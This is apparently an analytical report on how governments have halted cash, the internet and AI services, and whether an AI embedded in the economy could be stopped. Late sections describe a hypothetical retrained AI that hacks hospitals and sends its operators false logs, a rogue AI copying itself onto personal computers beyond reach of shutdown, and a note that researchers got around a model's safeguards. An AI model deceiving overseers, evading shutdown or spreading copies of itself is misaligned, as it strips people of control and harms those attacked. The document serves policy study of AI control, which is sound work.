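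India had no official monthly figures for jobs or output by district, so Chodorow-Reich and colleagues used a private survey of about 110,000 adults a month and satellite images of light at night, both of which also cover informal businesses. Employment growth was about 4 percentage points lower in a district with 33% of its cash than in one with 70%, and growth in night light was about 14 points lower. Earlier research suggests that output changes by about 0.3% for every 1% change in light, so the satellite images imply that output growth was also about 4 points lower, and two such different sources are unlikely to agree by chance.

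Summed over all districts, the results imply that national output and employment in November and December were at least 3% lower than they would otherwise have been. October was unaffected, so the loss for the whole quarter was about 2%. Bank lending was also at least 2% lower. These are minimum figures because factories in well-supplied districts also lost customers in districts without cash, and the comparison doesn't include that loss. The effects faded over the next few months.

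A 3% loss is about what economists would expect if interest rates rose sharply, by around two percentage points. But it is small given that usable cash fell by more than half. Many people found other ways to pay. Between October and December, electronic wallet payments doubled and card payments in shops rose sixfold, and both grew fastest where cash was scarcest. The government also let people use old notes for some essentials, such as utility bills and train tickets, and withdraw extra cash for weddings. It changed the rules so often that the central bank issued 21 press releases about them in November.

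These substitutes and exemptions help explain why the government could persist. People had also kept their money, though they had lost access to it as cash, and they could still spend a bank balance by card or cheque. And the shortage kept easing. The median district had 83% of its earlier cash by March 2017 and all of it by June.

The way India measures its economy may also have helped the government. Informal businesses employ 81% of workers and were probably hit hardest, but statisticians estimated their quarterly output mainly from data on formal firms, so official growth showed no clear drop. In March 2017, Modi's party won the election in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. The Supreme Court did not rule until January 2023, when it upheld the withdrawal.

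The withdrawal was less successful against untaxed money. People returned 99% of the old notes, although some had expected anyone with illicit cash to let it expire rather than explain it to a bank.

### Why Nigeria gave way

Nigeria tried something similar six years later. In October 2022 its central bank announced that it would redesign the 200-, 500- and 1,000-naira notes, the largest worth about $2. The new notes appeared in mid-December, and people had until the end of January to hand in the old ones, according to GBC Ghana Online. There were far too few new notes, and many people slept outside banks because they had no cash for food.

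The central bank moved the deadline to 10 February. The Supreme Court then suspended it, Central Banking's *Nigeria cash changeover hangs in balance after court order* reported. The central bank ignored the order, according to The EastAfrican's *Nigeria's Supreme Court says old Naira notes legal until December*. The old notes stopped being legal tender on 11 February. After violent protests, the government agreed to reissue the old 200-naira notes for a limited time, CNN (2023) reported, but President Muhammadu Buhari refused to bring back the two larger notes.

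On 3 March the Supreme Court declared the whole policy invalid and kept the old notes in use until the end of the year. It ruled mainly on procedural grounds, because Buhari had not consulted the states. Justice Emmanuel Agim said that a president who skips this duty is a dictator, according to DW's *Nigeria Supreme Court declares currency revamp invalid*. In November 2023, when people had begun hoarding notes ahead of the new deadline, the court removed the deadline, Nairametrics (2023) reported.

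The old notes had been invalid for less than three weeks when the court ruled, whereas the same central bank kept its order against cryptocurrency in force for almost three years. Far more Nigerians needed cash than cryptocurrency, and they needed it every day.

One difference between Nigeria, which gave way, and India, which did not, is that many Nigerians had no substitute for cash. About 36% did not use a bank account, according to DW, so they could not switch to cards or transfers. Dependence on cash alone can't explain the different outcomes, because Indians needed cash too. Neither can lack of warning, since Nigerians had three months' notice and Indians had less than four hours.

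Buhari also faced stronger opponents. Sixteen states challenged the policy, and some of their governors belonged to his own party. The shortage came just before a presidential election, so governors had good reason to distance themselves from it. Buhari himself was leaving office. Protesters had won back only the smallest of the three notes, and the court's first order had no effect, so ending the policy probably took protesters, governors and judges together.

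### How a state cuts off the internet

A country's internet traffic passes through a few companies, and a government shuts it down by giving them orders. In Uganda, the communications regulator told mobile operators to suspend public access at 6 p.m. on 13 January 2026, two days before a presidential election and eight days after the authorities had called talk of a shutdown false. Traffic fell to almost nothing at once, according to *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), a review by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many of the world's websites.

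Iran's system is even more centralized. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) explains that domestic providers depend on one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, for most of their connections abroad. The company can cut these connections in two ways. It can withdraw the announcements that other networks use to find routes to Iranian addresses, so that computers elsewhere can no longer reach the country. Or it can leave the announcements in place and discard the traffic when it arrives at the border.

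In 2019 Iran cut internet access partly by withdrawing address blocks from global routing, and the share visible abroad fell from 85% to 55%. In 2026 the share stayed above 80% while almost all the traffic disappeared. Filtering traffic at the border lets the government keep access open for approved users and websites.

Most recent national shutdowns have been short:

| Country | Start | Length | Occasion |
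|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 29 October 2025 | 5 days | Election |
| Iran | 8 January 2026 | About 2½ weeks | Protests |
| Uganda | 13 January 2026 | 4 days, then partial until 26 January | Election |
| Iran | 28 February 2026 | 88 days | War |
| Republic of Congo | 15 March 2026 | 60 hours | Election |
| Sudan | 13 April 2026 | Ten cuts of about 3½ hours | School exams |

The figure for Tanzania is from *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the yearly report of Access Now, which campaigns against shutdowns. The figures for Sudan and Iran's second shutdown are from *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026). The rest are from Cloudflare's review.

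Rosson and Anthonio count 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most since Access Now began tracking them in 2016. National blackouts are much rarer. The count also includes blocks of single platforms such as WhatsApp, local cuts in India and Myanmar, and Russian attacks on Ukraine's power supply.

### What stayed on in Iran

Iran's internet shutdowns have become longer. The 2019 shutdown lasted about six days. According to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026), the government cut mobile networks only at night in 2022, for roughly 100 hours in all, and left fixed lines on to limit the economic and political damage. A shutdown in June 2025 cut international traffic by about 90% for two weeks.

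Iran's government could keep the country off the global internet for 88 days in 2026 largely because it had built a domestic substitute, the National Information Network. This network connects Iranian users to Iranian services without sending traffic abroad, so government offices and critical services can keep working when international connections are cut. In the first days of the January shutdown, the authorities cut this network and landlines as well. That isolated people more completely, but was probably too disruptive to continue for months.

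The government also exempted some people from the shutdown by letting users with "white SIM cards" reach the outside internet. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026), a review of Iranian posts on X, describes complaints that institutions linked to the Revolutionary Guards, a powerful branch of the armed forces, stayed online while students and businesses lost access. Two of the posts were so similar in wording and timing that they may have been part of a campaign, but Cloudflare also mentions reports of white SIM cards.

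It is hard to know how well the domestic substitute worked because outside researchers can measure Iran's connections to the rest of the world but not traffic that stays inside the country. Even the external measurements can mislead. After each shutdown ended, internet scans appeared to show about 3.6 times as many Iranian devices as before, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka showed that most of these were border equipment replying for addresses that had no computer. Traffic is a better guide, and by Ohlsen's account it settled at roughly 59% of its earlier level.

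### How much a shutdown costs

Published cost estimates usually rest on simple multiplication:

loss = GDP per day × share of GDP that depends on the internet × share of access cut × days

If a country produces $1 billion a day and a tenth of that depends on the internet, a 20-day shutdown that cuts 95% of access would cost $1.9 billion. But nobody knows well what share of output depends on the internet, and doubling that share would double the estimate.

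The method can overstate the loss because it doesn't account for how people adapt. A customer may buy the same phone a week later or order it by telephone. India's cash shortage illustrates how large this error can be. If cash paid for half of India's output, the same arithmetic would predict a 29% loss in December 2016, when usable cash in the median district was 58% below normal. That is about ten times the lower bound that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found.

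The formula can also underestimate the harm. A shop outside the "digital economy" may still need the internet to take card payments or order stock. A long shutdown can put firms out of business, so the losses continue after the connection returns. The formula also covers only financial losses, but people caught in a conflict may need a phone signal to learn of an air strike or call for medical help.

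Comparing districts, as the Indian study did, would be more reliable, but a national shutdown leaves no connected districts to compare. Researchers could learn more from local shutdowns, and India alone had dozens in 2025. The problem is worse for Iran because its long shutdown began on the day the United States and Israel attacked. MTV Lebanon reported that Iran's communications minister acknowledged direct losses from the wartime restrictions, but separating them from war damage would be very difficult. Any single figure for the cost is best read as a rough guess at its order of magnitude.

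### Who pays, and how long a government can hold out

Substitutes and exemptions reduce the harm from a shutdown, but they help some people more than others. In India, people with bank cards could keep shopping, while a labourer who worked for cash might not get paid. In Iran, many women had founded or worked for small online businesses before the war. Kaviani found that women bore the greatest burden when these businesses collapsed, in *Žene snose najveći teret blokade interneta u Iranu*, a report for Radio Free Europe. One Iranian quoted by Digital Impact Lab went offline for four or five days at a time to save up for the next VPN connection.

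This unevenness helps a government keep a shutdown in place. Officials who keep their own internet connections feel less pressure to restore everyone else's, and poorer users have fewer ways to press the government to end it. Nigeria's shortage was unusual because powerful people took up the cause of those without cash.

Governments also differ in how much force they will use. Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025 because they had not registered with the authorities. The rest of the internet stayed on, so this was much milder than Iran's shutdown. Protests followed, at first over the ban and soon also over corruption and the economy. More than 75 people died, according to reports cited by Rosson and Anthonio. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. For Iran, Rosson and Anthonio cite more than 7,000 confirmed killings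 connected with the protests that led to the January shutdown, and the government stayed in power. Iran's domestic network made it possible to sustain the long shutdown, but repression probably mattered as much.

A government with a good substitute can therefore keep an essential system off for months, while one without a substitute may have only days or weeks before it must give in or use more force. How long a government could keep an AI system off would likewise depend on what fallback its users had.

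### Satellite links

Some Iranians got around the shutdown with Starlink, a satellite service whose terminals exchange data directly with satellites, bypassing the state's gateway. To prevent such use, Iran made it a crime to buy or use unlicensed terminals, Syria confiscated terminals, and Tanzania extended its shutdown order to satellite services. Rosson and Anthonio count 14 satellite shutdowns in seven countries in 2025, up from four the year before. Starlink has an operator, so a government that licenses the service can give it orders, but Iran has no such power over it.

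Bitcoin can remain usable during an internet shutdown if even a little traffic gets through. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Iranian bitcoin activity fell to about 20% of normal near the start of the long shutdown but had passed 75% by the end, while internet traffic was still below 1%. This was possible because a bitcoin payment takes only a few hundred bytes, far less than a photograph. It isn't clear from the data who was paying, and it may have been exempt institutions more than households.

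Cutting off more infrastructure does not necessarily stop people from getting around a shutdown. In 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, phone lines and internet service to places just across its border with Myanmar, where criminal groups ran online fraud centres. The centres switched to Starlink and their own generators, and sold electricity to their neighbours at a large markup.

On 30 September 2026 Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink became widespread, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab, which followed the statement through posts on X, thinks he was mainly trying to discourage people from buying terminals. A power cut would also stop banks, hospitals, water pumps, the domestic network and much of the state's own work, while a battery-powered terminal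 might stay online.

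## AI services that were blocked or withdrawn

Governments have blocked several AI services since 2023, and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has withdrawn a model that some users fought to keep. These systems were much easier to stop than Bitcoin. A chatbot usually runs on computers that its maker owns or rents, so the maker can turn it off for everyone. Open-weight models are the exception, because users can keep copies of their trained parameters (weights). One of the blocked services, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used such a model.

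### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the president of Italy's data protection authority (Garante Privacy) issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, restates some of the grounds, which were that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

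The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI then blocked users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The authority didn't need banks, internet providers or police, because one company could end the service and was willing to. In April the authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI made certain changes by the end of the month, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. Service resumed on 28 April.

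Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used the ban to estimate how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. It followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in output in Italy with the change in other European countries, which had no ban. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that hide a user's location rose.

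The loss of ChatGPT probably can't explain a fall that large. Even if a third of the programmers had used it and all of them had stopped work, output would have fallen by only a third. Some of the drop may be chance, and some programmers may have spent those two days looking for a way around the block. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that the ban initially cut Italian developers' productivity by 8.7%, a more plausible figure.

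The average 8.7% fall in output may understate how much programmers lost when they could not use ChatGPT, because some may have kept using it through a VPN. Searches for "VPN" rose in Italy during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. If a fifth of the developers kept access this way and worked as before, the others would have produced about 11% less. Nobody knows the real share, because the search data cover all internet users in Italy and don't show who used a VPN.

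Kreitmeir and Raschky's later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used a larger sample of over 36,000 GitHub users. It found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Beginners may have been losing time on answers they couldn't recognize as wrong. If so, the result depended on how good ChatGPT was in early 2023.

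Programmers also had a substitute in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology and stayed available throughout the ban. Some Italian developers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine, but there was little other resistance, and the ban ended because OpenAI and the regulator reached terms. The order suppressed use for four weeks but did not remove ChatGPT from the country. Few firms had built anything on ChatGPT by then, so the case is weak evidence of how a ban would affect an economy where many had.

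### The US order to stop using Claude

In February 2026 the United States government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Intelligence and defence agencies had used it since 2024. The Pentagon used it in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence data, and on other classified systems.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Officials argued that a supplier should not be able to restrict lawful military operations. On 24 February, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he might exclude it as a risk to national security, or declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from *Order on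 Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judgment of the US District Court for the Northern District of California in one of two lawsuits that Anthropic brought.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump tells every agency to stop using Claude immediately, but gives those such as the Pentagon six months |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer sets a limit of 180 days for removing Anthropic's products |
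| 26 March | The California court suspends the orders |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a second Pentagon order, made under a different law |
| 27 August | The California court rules against the government on most of Anthropic's claims |
| 10 September | A Pentagon official says that about 90% of the work has moved to other models |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second order |
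| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

The appeals court's dates are from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the last entry is from BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

Civilian agencies stopped using Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked it on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude but did not tell staff to find out what depended on it until three days later. This speed suggests that few of the agencies had built much on Claude, though some may have accepted the disruption.

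Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during strikes on Iran that began hours after Trump's order. The order allowed for a transition, so the military was not breaking it, but the government was relying on Claude in a war while calling its maker a security risk. Trump also threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out.

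Anthropic could not have switched off the military's copies of Claude. The government had argued that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the district court found undisputed evidence that Anthropic only supplied the model and could not "access, alter, or shut down" it once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed it. The company's usage restrictions were only contract terms, and it could not see the military's prompts. An AI company is therefore a good control point for a service that it runs itself, as in Italy, but a poor one for copies installed on a customer's systems, which the customer has to remove.

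Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, according to Scientific American. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the official in charge of the move, as saying in September that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model from any company. The 180 days ended on 1 September, so the Pentagon finished about a month late, a little over seven months after Trump's order.

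Michael said that users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster. But he had led the failed negotiations, so he had a reason to describe the move as a success. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home was worth four hours on government systems. The official was mainly complaining about the government's software, which did not let staff build AI agents or connect a model to their email. Still, someone who gets that much more done at home would be tempted to take work there, and an order covering government computers would not stop them.

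Contractors had less warning than the Pentagon. Hegseth had announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the order, and trade associations told the court that it had thrown workflows into "disarray". One partner replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government later told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside their military contracts, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. For a month, companies had reason to stop using Claude in ways the government would later say were allowed, much as some of Tornado Cash's users and builders had gone further than the sanctions required.

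The two courts disagreed about how much evidence the government needed. The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, most of which it no longer defended, and that it had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The appeals court in Washington ruled that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the defence secretary's job. It had earlier refused to suspend the second order, balancing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology in wartime. The appeals court was much more willing to accept a prediction, at least from the military about its own suppliers, than India's Supreme Court, which wanted evidence of damage before letting a regulator cut off an industry. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

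MeriTalk reported that after the first rulings, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could keep working for other agencies. In April, news reports in the court record described NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, starting to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. In September, Anthropic extended its offer of Claude to federal agencies at $1 per user through the end of October, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026).

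The Pentagon's removal of Claude resembles a national removal on the scale of one institution, since Claude left the systems covered by the order but remained in use elsewhere. The court suspended the wider ban on civilian use after four weeks. The Pentagon removed only one company's product and moved the same work to similar models from competitors. If it had needed to stop using all such models, it would have had to return the work to people or leave it undone, and the case does not show how long that would take.

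### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Many users objected, often under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model again in February 2026, and protests did not reverse the decision, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% described practical dependence on GPT-4o, such as having built it into a way of working. One user called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". About 27% expressed attachment to the model as something like a companion. Since 6% did both, roughly two thirds of the posts mentioned neither.

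Many users complained that OpenAI had taken away their choice. Paying customers in particular felt they should be able to pick their own tools, and some saw this as more a matter of principle than convenience. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), also found mixed motives in about 57,000 posts. Some 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, a similar share concerned trust in OpenAI, 11% were about organizing the protest, and 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.

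These percentages describe posts, not ChatGPT's users, so the studies are better evidence of why people resisted than of how many did. People who didn't mind the change had no reason to use the hashtag, and a few committed protesters can write many posts. A firm that depended on GPT-4o might also have complained to OpenAI privately.

Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in 2023 that some people would fight the shutdown of an AI, and the protest supports this on a small scale. It also suggests that Bitcoin is an imperfect guide to their motives, because Bitcoin's owners have money at stake, whereas some of GPT-4o's users described losing a companion or a substitute for a therapist. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. This could happen even if the model wanted nothing, since a company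 that trains a chatbot to be pleasant may make it harder to withdraw as a side effect.

Users called the newer models cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested several generations of OpenAI's models and did not find that empathy was the difference. If the study is right, a replacement that scores as well as the old model may still not satisfy people who are attached to the old one.

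OpenAI had full technical control throughout because the model ran on servers it controlled. Users had no copy of the weights, so they could not keep the model running themselves, and there was practically no leakage. At best, they could ask another model to write in a similar style. The protesters' power was commercial, because paying customers can cancel their subscriptions. A company may well give way to that pressure when a government acting on safety grounds would not.

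Because of the protest, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. When it eventually retired the model, ChatGPT users in every country lost it at once, which is closer to a global halt than anything a state has done to Bitcoin or Tornado Cash. But OpenAI was retiring its own model and had a newer product to offer. It could presumably bring GPT-4o back, as it had done before.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's model

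DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Most people used it through a free app or website, which sent their questions to the company's servers in China. But DeepSeek also published the model's weights, so anyone with suitable computers could run R1 without further contact with the company.

Governments acted mainly against DeepSeek's app. On 28 January, the Italian authority that had stopped ChatGPT asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The next day, the app was missing from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy, according to Bernabei and Jones (2025). The authority then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. Taiwan and Australia barred the service from government devices, and Fortune (2025) reported that NASA and the US Navy had blocked their employees from using it.

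South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek was not open about passing data to third parties and might be collecting too much data. By 17 February, the app was no longer available in the country's app stores. About 1.2 million South Koreans had used DeepSeek on their phones in one week of January, making it second only to ChatGPT (Dataconomy, 2025). People who had already downloaded the app could still use it (Fortune), and the website still worked (Nover, *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*). The regulator could only advise existing users to delete the app or avoid entering personal information.

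The measure therefore stopped only new downloads, which at most slowed the service's growth. It was the weakest kind of suppression, and it lasted about ten weeks before the app returned to the stores. Few people are likely to have depended on an app that had been popular for a month, and ChatGPT was available as a substitute, so the lack of an outcry like the one over GPT-4o is unsurprising. The restrictions on government devices were probably more effective, because an agency controls its own computers and can discipline its staff.

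After these orders, a company in Seoul could still download R1's weights and run the model on its own machines, and a company in another country could offer it as a service under a different name. The full model has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. That is too much for an ordinary home computer's memory, but a business could rent a large enough server. DeepSeek also published much smaller models trained on R1's answers, and some of these run on a laptop.

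The regulators could still achieve their aim while the weights remained available. They were worried about personal data going to China, and a copy running in Seoul need not send any there. If they had been worried about what the model could do, such as help someone make a weapon, blocking the app would have done little good. They would have had to get websites around the world to remove the files and then find the copies people had already made.

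Unlike Tornado Cash, a downloaded model works just as well when nobody else uses it. But the copy doesn't improve, so many users may give it up once they can get a better model from a company that a state can regulate.

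## Whether an AI system embedded in the economy could be stopped

One government's order can take a leading AI model offline in every country. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the order later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

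No state has managed anything like this with Bitcoin. But nobody could download the two models, and they were so new that few customers had probably come to rely on them. A model that people have copied, or that hospitals and banks need every day, would be much harder to stop.

### Where a state could act

Against AI a state has more control points than it has against Bitcoin, though some are weaker than they look:

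| Control point | Against Bitcoin | Against AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Old mining machines keep running | Strong for future systems, weak for chips already sold |
| Data centres | Strong against large mines, weak against small ones | Strong against training and large services, weak against single servers |
| Power companies | Strong once they know the address | Weaker, because data centres have backup generators |
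| Cloud companies | Miners and users hardly need them | Strong, because many AI users rent computing power |
| Model developers | No equivalent | Strong while the model runs only on computers they control |
| Holders of copies | A coin is useless if nobody accepts it | A copy stays useful to one person alone |

Companies train the leading models on many thousands of specialized chips, which come from a few dozen factories. A guest on a podcast from Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, pointed out that the supply chain runs through the United States and a few other democracies in East Asia and Europe. If those countries agreed, they could decide who gets the chips.

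*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready the controls for halting AI are. All three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI. They see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or checking that a factory has closed, but they put chips that enforce limits on their own use in the lowest category of readiness. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a more optimistic view from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that in 2024 proposed chips that run only with a valid licence. According to the article, versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against tampering.

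Closing chip factories does not affect chips already sold. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If the forecast is right, governments that wait two years to stop production will have ten times as much computing power to find.

AI training is easier to find than cryptocurrency mining because the chips have to work together. Each mining machine makes its own guesses, so a miner can spread a thousand machines across fifty sheds and lose little. Chips that train a model constantly exchange results, and poor links between them slow the work, so companies usually put them in one place. A very large data centre can use more electricity than 80,000 households, according to *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026). Jesse Jenkins, a climate modeller at Princeton, calls such sites "the largest single points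 of consumption of electricity in history" in an Atlantic article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

A popular AI service also has customers, a public web address and a way to collect payment, which all help a state find the people who run it. A Bitcoin mine has none of these because the network pays miners automatically, whoever they are.

Small-scale use is much harder to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. DeepSeek's full R1 model fits on one server with eight high-end chips, which draws roughly 10 kilowatts. Malaysia's power company struggled to find cryptocurrency mining sites that probably drew a little more than that on average.

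Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American officials could not stop an AI both quickly and legally by cutting its power. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup generators. A bitcoin mine has less reason to pay for generators, since an interruption costs it only the coins it would have earned.

Colgan and colleagues list six steps for stopping an AI, the last of which is cutting the power. Before that, the developer can watch for misbehaviour, revoke the AI's passwords and network access, or shut the model down. The data centre's operator can switch off the machines, and the state can order network companies to disconnect the site. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, retrains it for hacking work and runs it in rented space. The AI breaks into a few hundred organizations,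 including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs. The developer can't help because it doesn't control the retrained copy, and getting a court order against the data centre would take time. The paper excludes emergencies that threaten civilization, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are in much the same position as cryptocurrency exchanges. They know who pays them, and most newcomers need them. A state can make them check customers' identities and cut off suspects. But they can't cut off a firm that owns its servers, just as an exchange can't cut off someone who keeps bitcoin in a self-custodial wallet.

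### Copies that anyone can run

Open-weight models are the main source of leakage, and they are not far behind the best closed models. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

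If the United States ordered every American company to withdraw its closed models, anyone with enough hardware could still run a model about as good as the best closed ones were in early September.

The lag does give governments some time. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous skill, an open-weight model may have it three months later, and a government can try to prevent the open model's release in the meantime. Raschka's figure is based on overall benchmark scores, so the delay for any one skill could be much shorter or longer.

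Barnett and colleagues think governments could restrict open releases without new technology. But an American rule would not bind Moonshot, a Chinese company, unless China agreed to something similar. Methods for making a model's weights useless on other hardware, or impossible to retrain for a dangerous purpose, are still at an early stage.

Once a model's weights are publicly available, nobody has a list of who holds them. Police can at least see on Bitcoin's ledger that a payment took place, but a model running on a private server need not leave any public trace. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* warns that a legal power without the technical means to carry it out is "a declaration rather than a control".

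An AI agent might also copy itself. Barnett and colleagues think a rogue AI would be fairly easy to shut down while it stays in data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could do so once it had spread to personal computers. They suggest further research into switching off parts of the power grid, electromagnetic weapons and cyberweapons, all of which could themselves do great damage.

### A ban on something people can use alone

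In Hendrickson and Luther's model, a fairly mild penalty can end the use of bitcoin as money, because it becomes worthless once enough sellers expect others to refuse it. An AI model doesn't need anyone else to accept it. Suppose that running a banned model is worth B dollars a month to a user after costs, and that the best legal alternative is worth L dollars. If d is the chance that the authorities catch the user in a given month, the penalty that just cancels the advantage is:

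P = (B − L)/d

If B is $300, L is $100 and d is 1%, the penalty has to exceed $20,000. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of other users, so it stays at $20,000 even if nine in ten of them give up, whereas in the simple version of the bitcoin model it would fall by 90%.

People who run a model at home are also harder to catch than people who spend bitcoin. A police officer can pose as a shopkeeper who takes bitcoin, but someone running a model at home doesn't have to deal with anyone. If the chance of detection is only one in ten thousand a month, the threshold rises to $2 million.

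A firm can be more tempted to break the ban when its competitors obey it. If they have gone back to human translators, a translation company can undercut them by secretly using AI, so B rises as more firms comply. With money, B falls as more people comply.

Better legal alternatives make a ban much easier to enforce. If L rises to $280, the threshold falls from $20,000 to $2,000, so a government could suppress one dangerous model fairly easily while people could legally use others that were nearly as good. L normally rises as legal models improve, so many people would abandon an old copy. But if governments halted all AI development, legal models would stop improving and banned copies would stay appealing for longer.

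Some users would remain easy to catch. A large firm has employees who might report it, and anyone selling access to a banned model has to find customers, who might be police. A ban would therefore probably end most open commercial use, but some individuals, criminals and foreign services would continue. That may be enough for a government that wants to protect jobs, but not if a single user could cause a catastrophe.

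### Many users, or no substitute

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is over 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

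Five in six employees did not use AI every day that autumn, which suggests that most American workplaces could have carried on if it had stopped working. But the surveys may miss indirect use, because someone who never opens a chatbot can still rely on software with an AI model inside it.

The number of users is also a poor measure of what happens when they lose the system. An insurance company might have 1,000 people who use AI to draft emails, while a power company has ten who use it to balance the regional grid. Without AI, the insurance staff would write their own emails and finish work a little later. If the power company no longer employs anyone who can balance the grid by hand, the region may lose electricity.

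Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organization can keep the legal right to switch off an AI, and physical access to it, and still be unable to act because it has no workable alternative. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that shutting down an AI built into power grids, communications and finance could disrupt civilization. That prediction concerns deeper integration than the late-2026 surveys show in any country.

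The difficulty also depends on how many models a government wants to stop. The Pentagon could replace Claude with similar models, but if a government had to stop all advanced models at once, a firm that used one AI as the backup for another would lose both.

Countries that rely on foreign AI suppliers can also lose access because of another government's order. The June order came from Washington, but users in Britain and India also lost the models. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the view that British firms should rely less on foreign technology, whatever emergency powers their own government has. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises organizations everywhere to plan for a shutdown that could disrupt their daily work.

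### The state as a user, and its rivals

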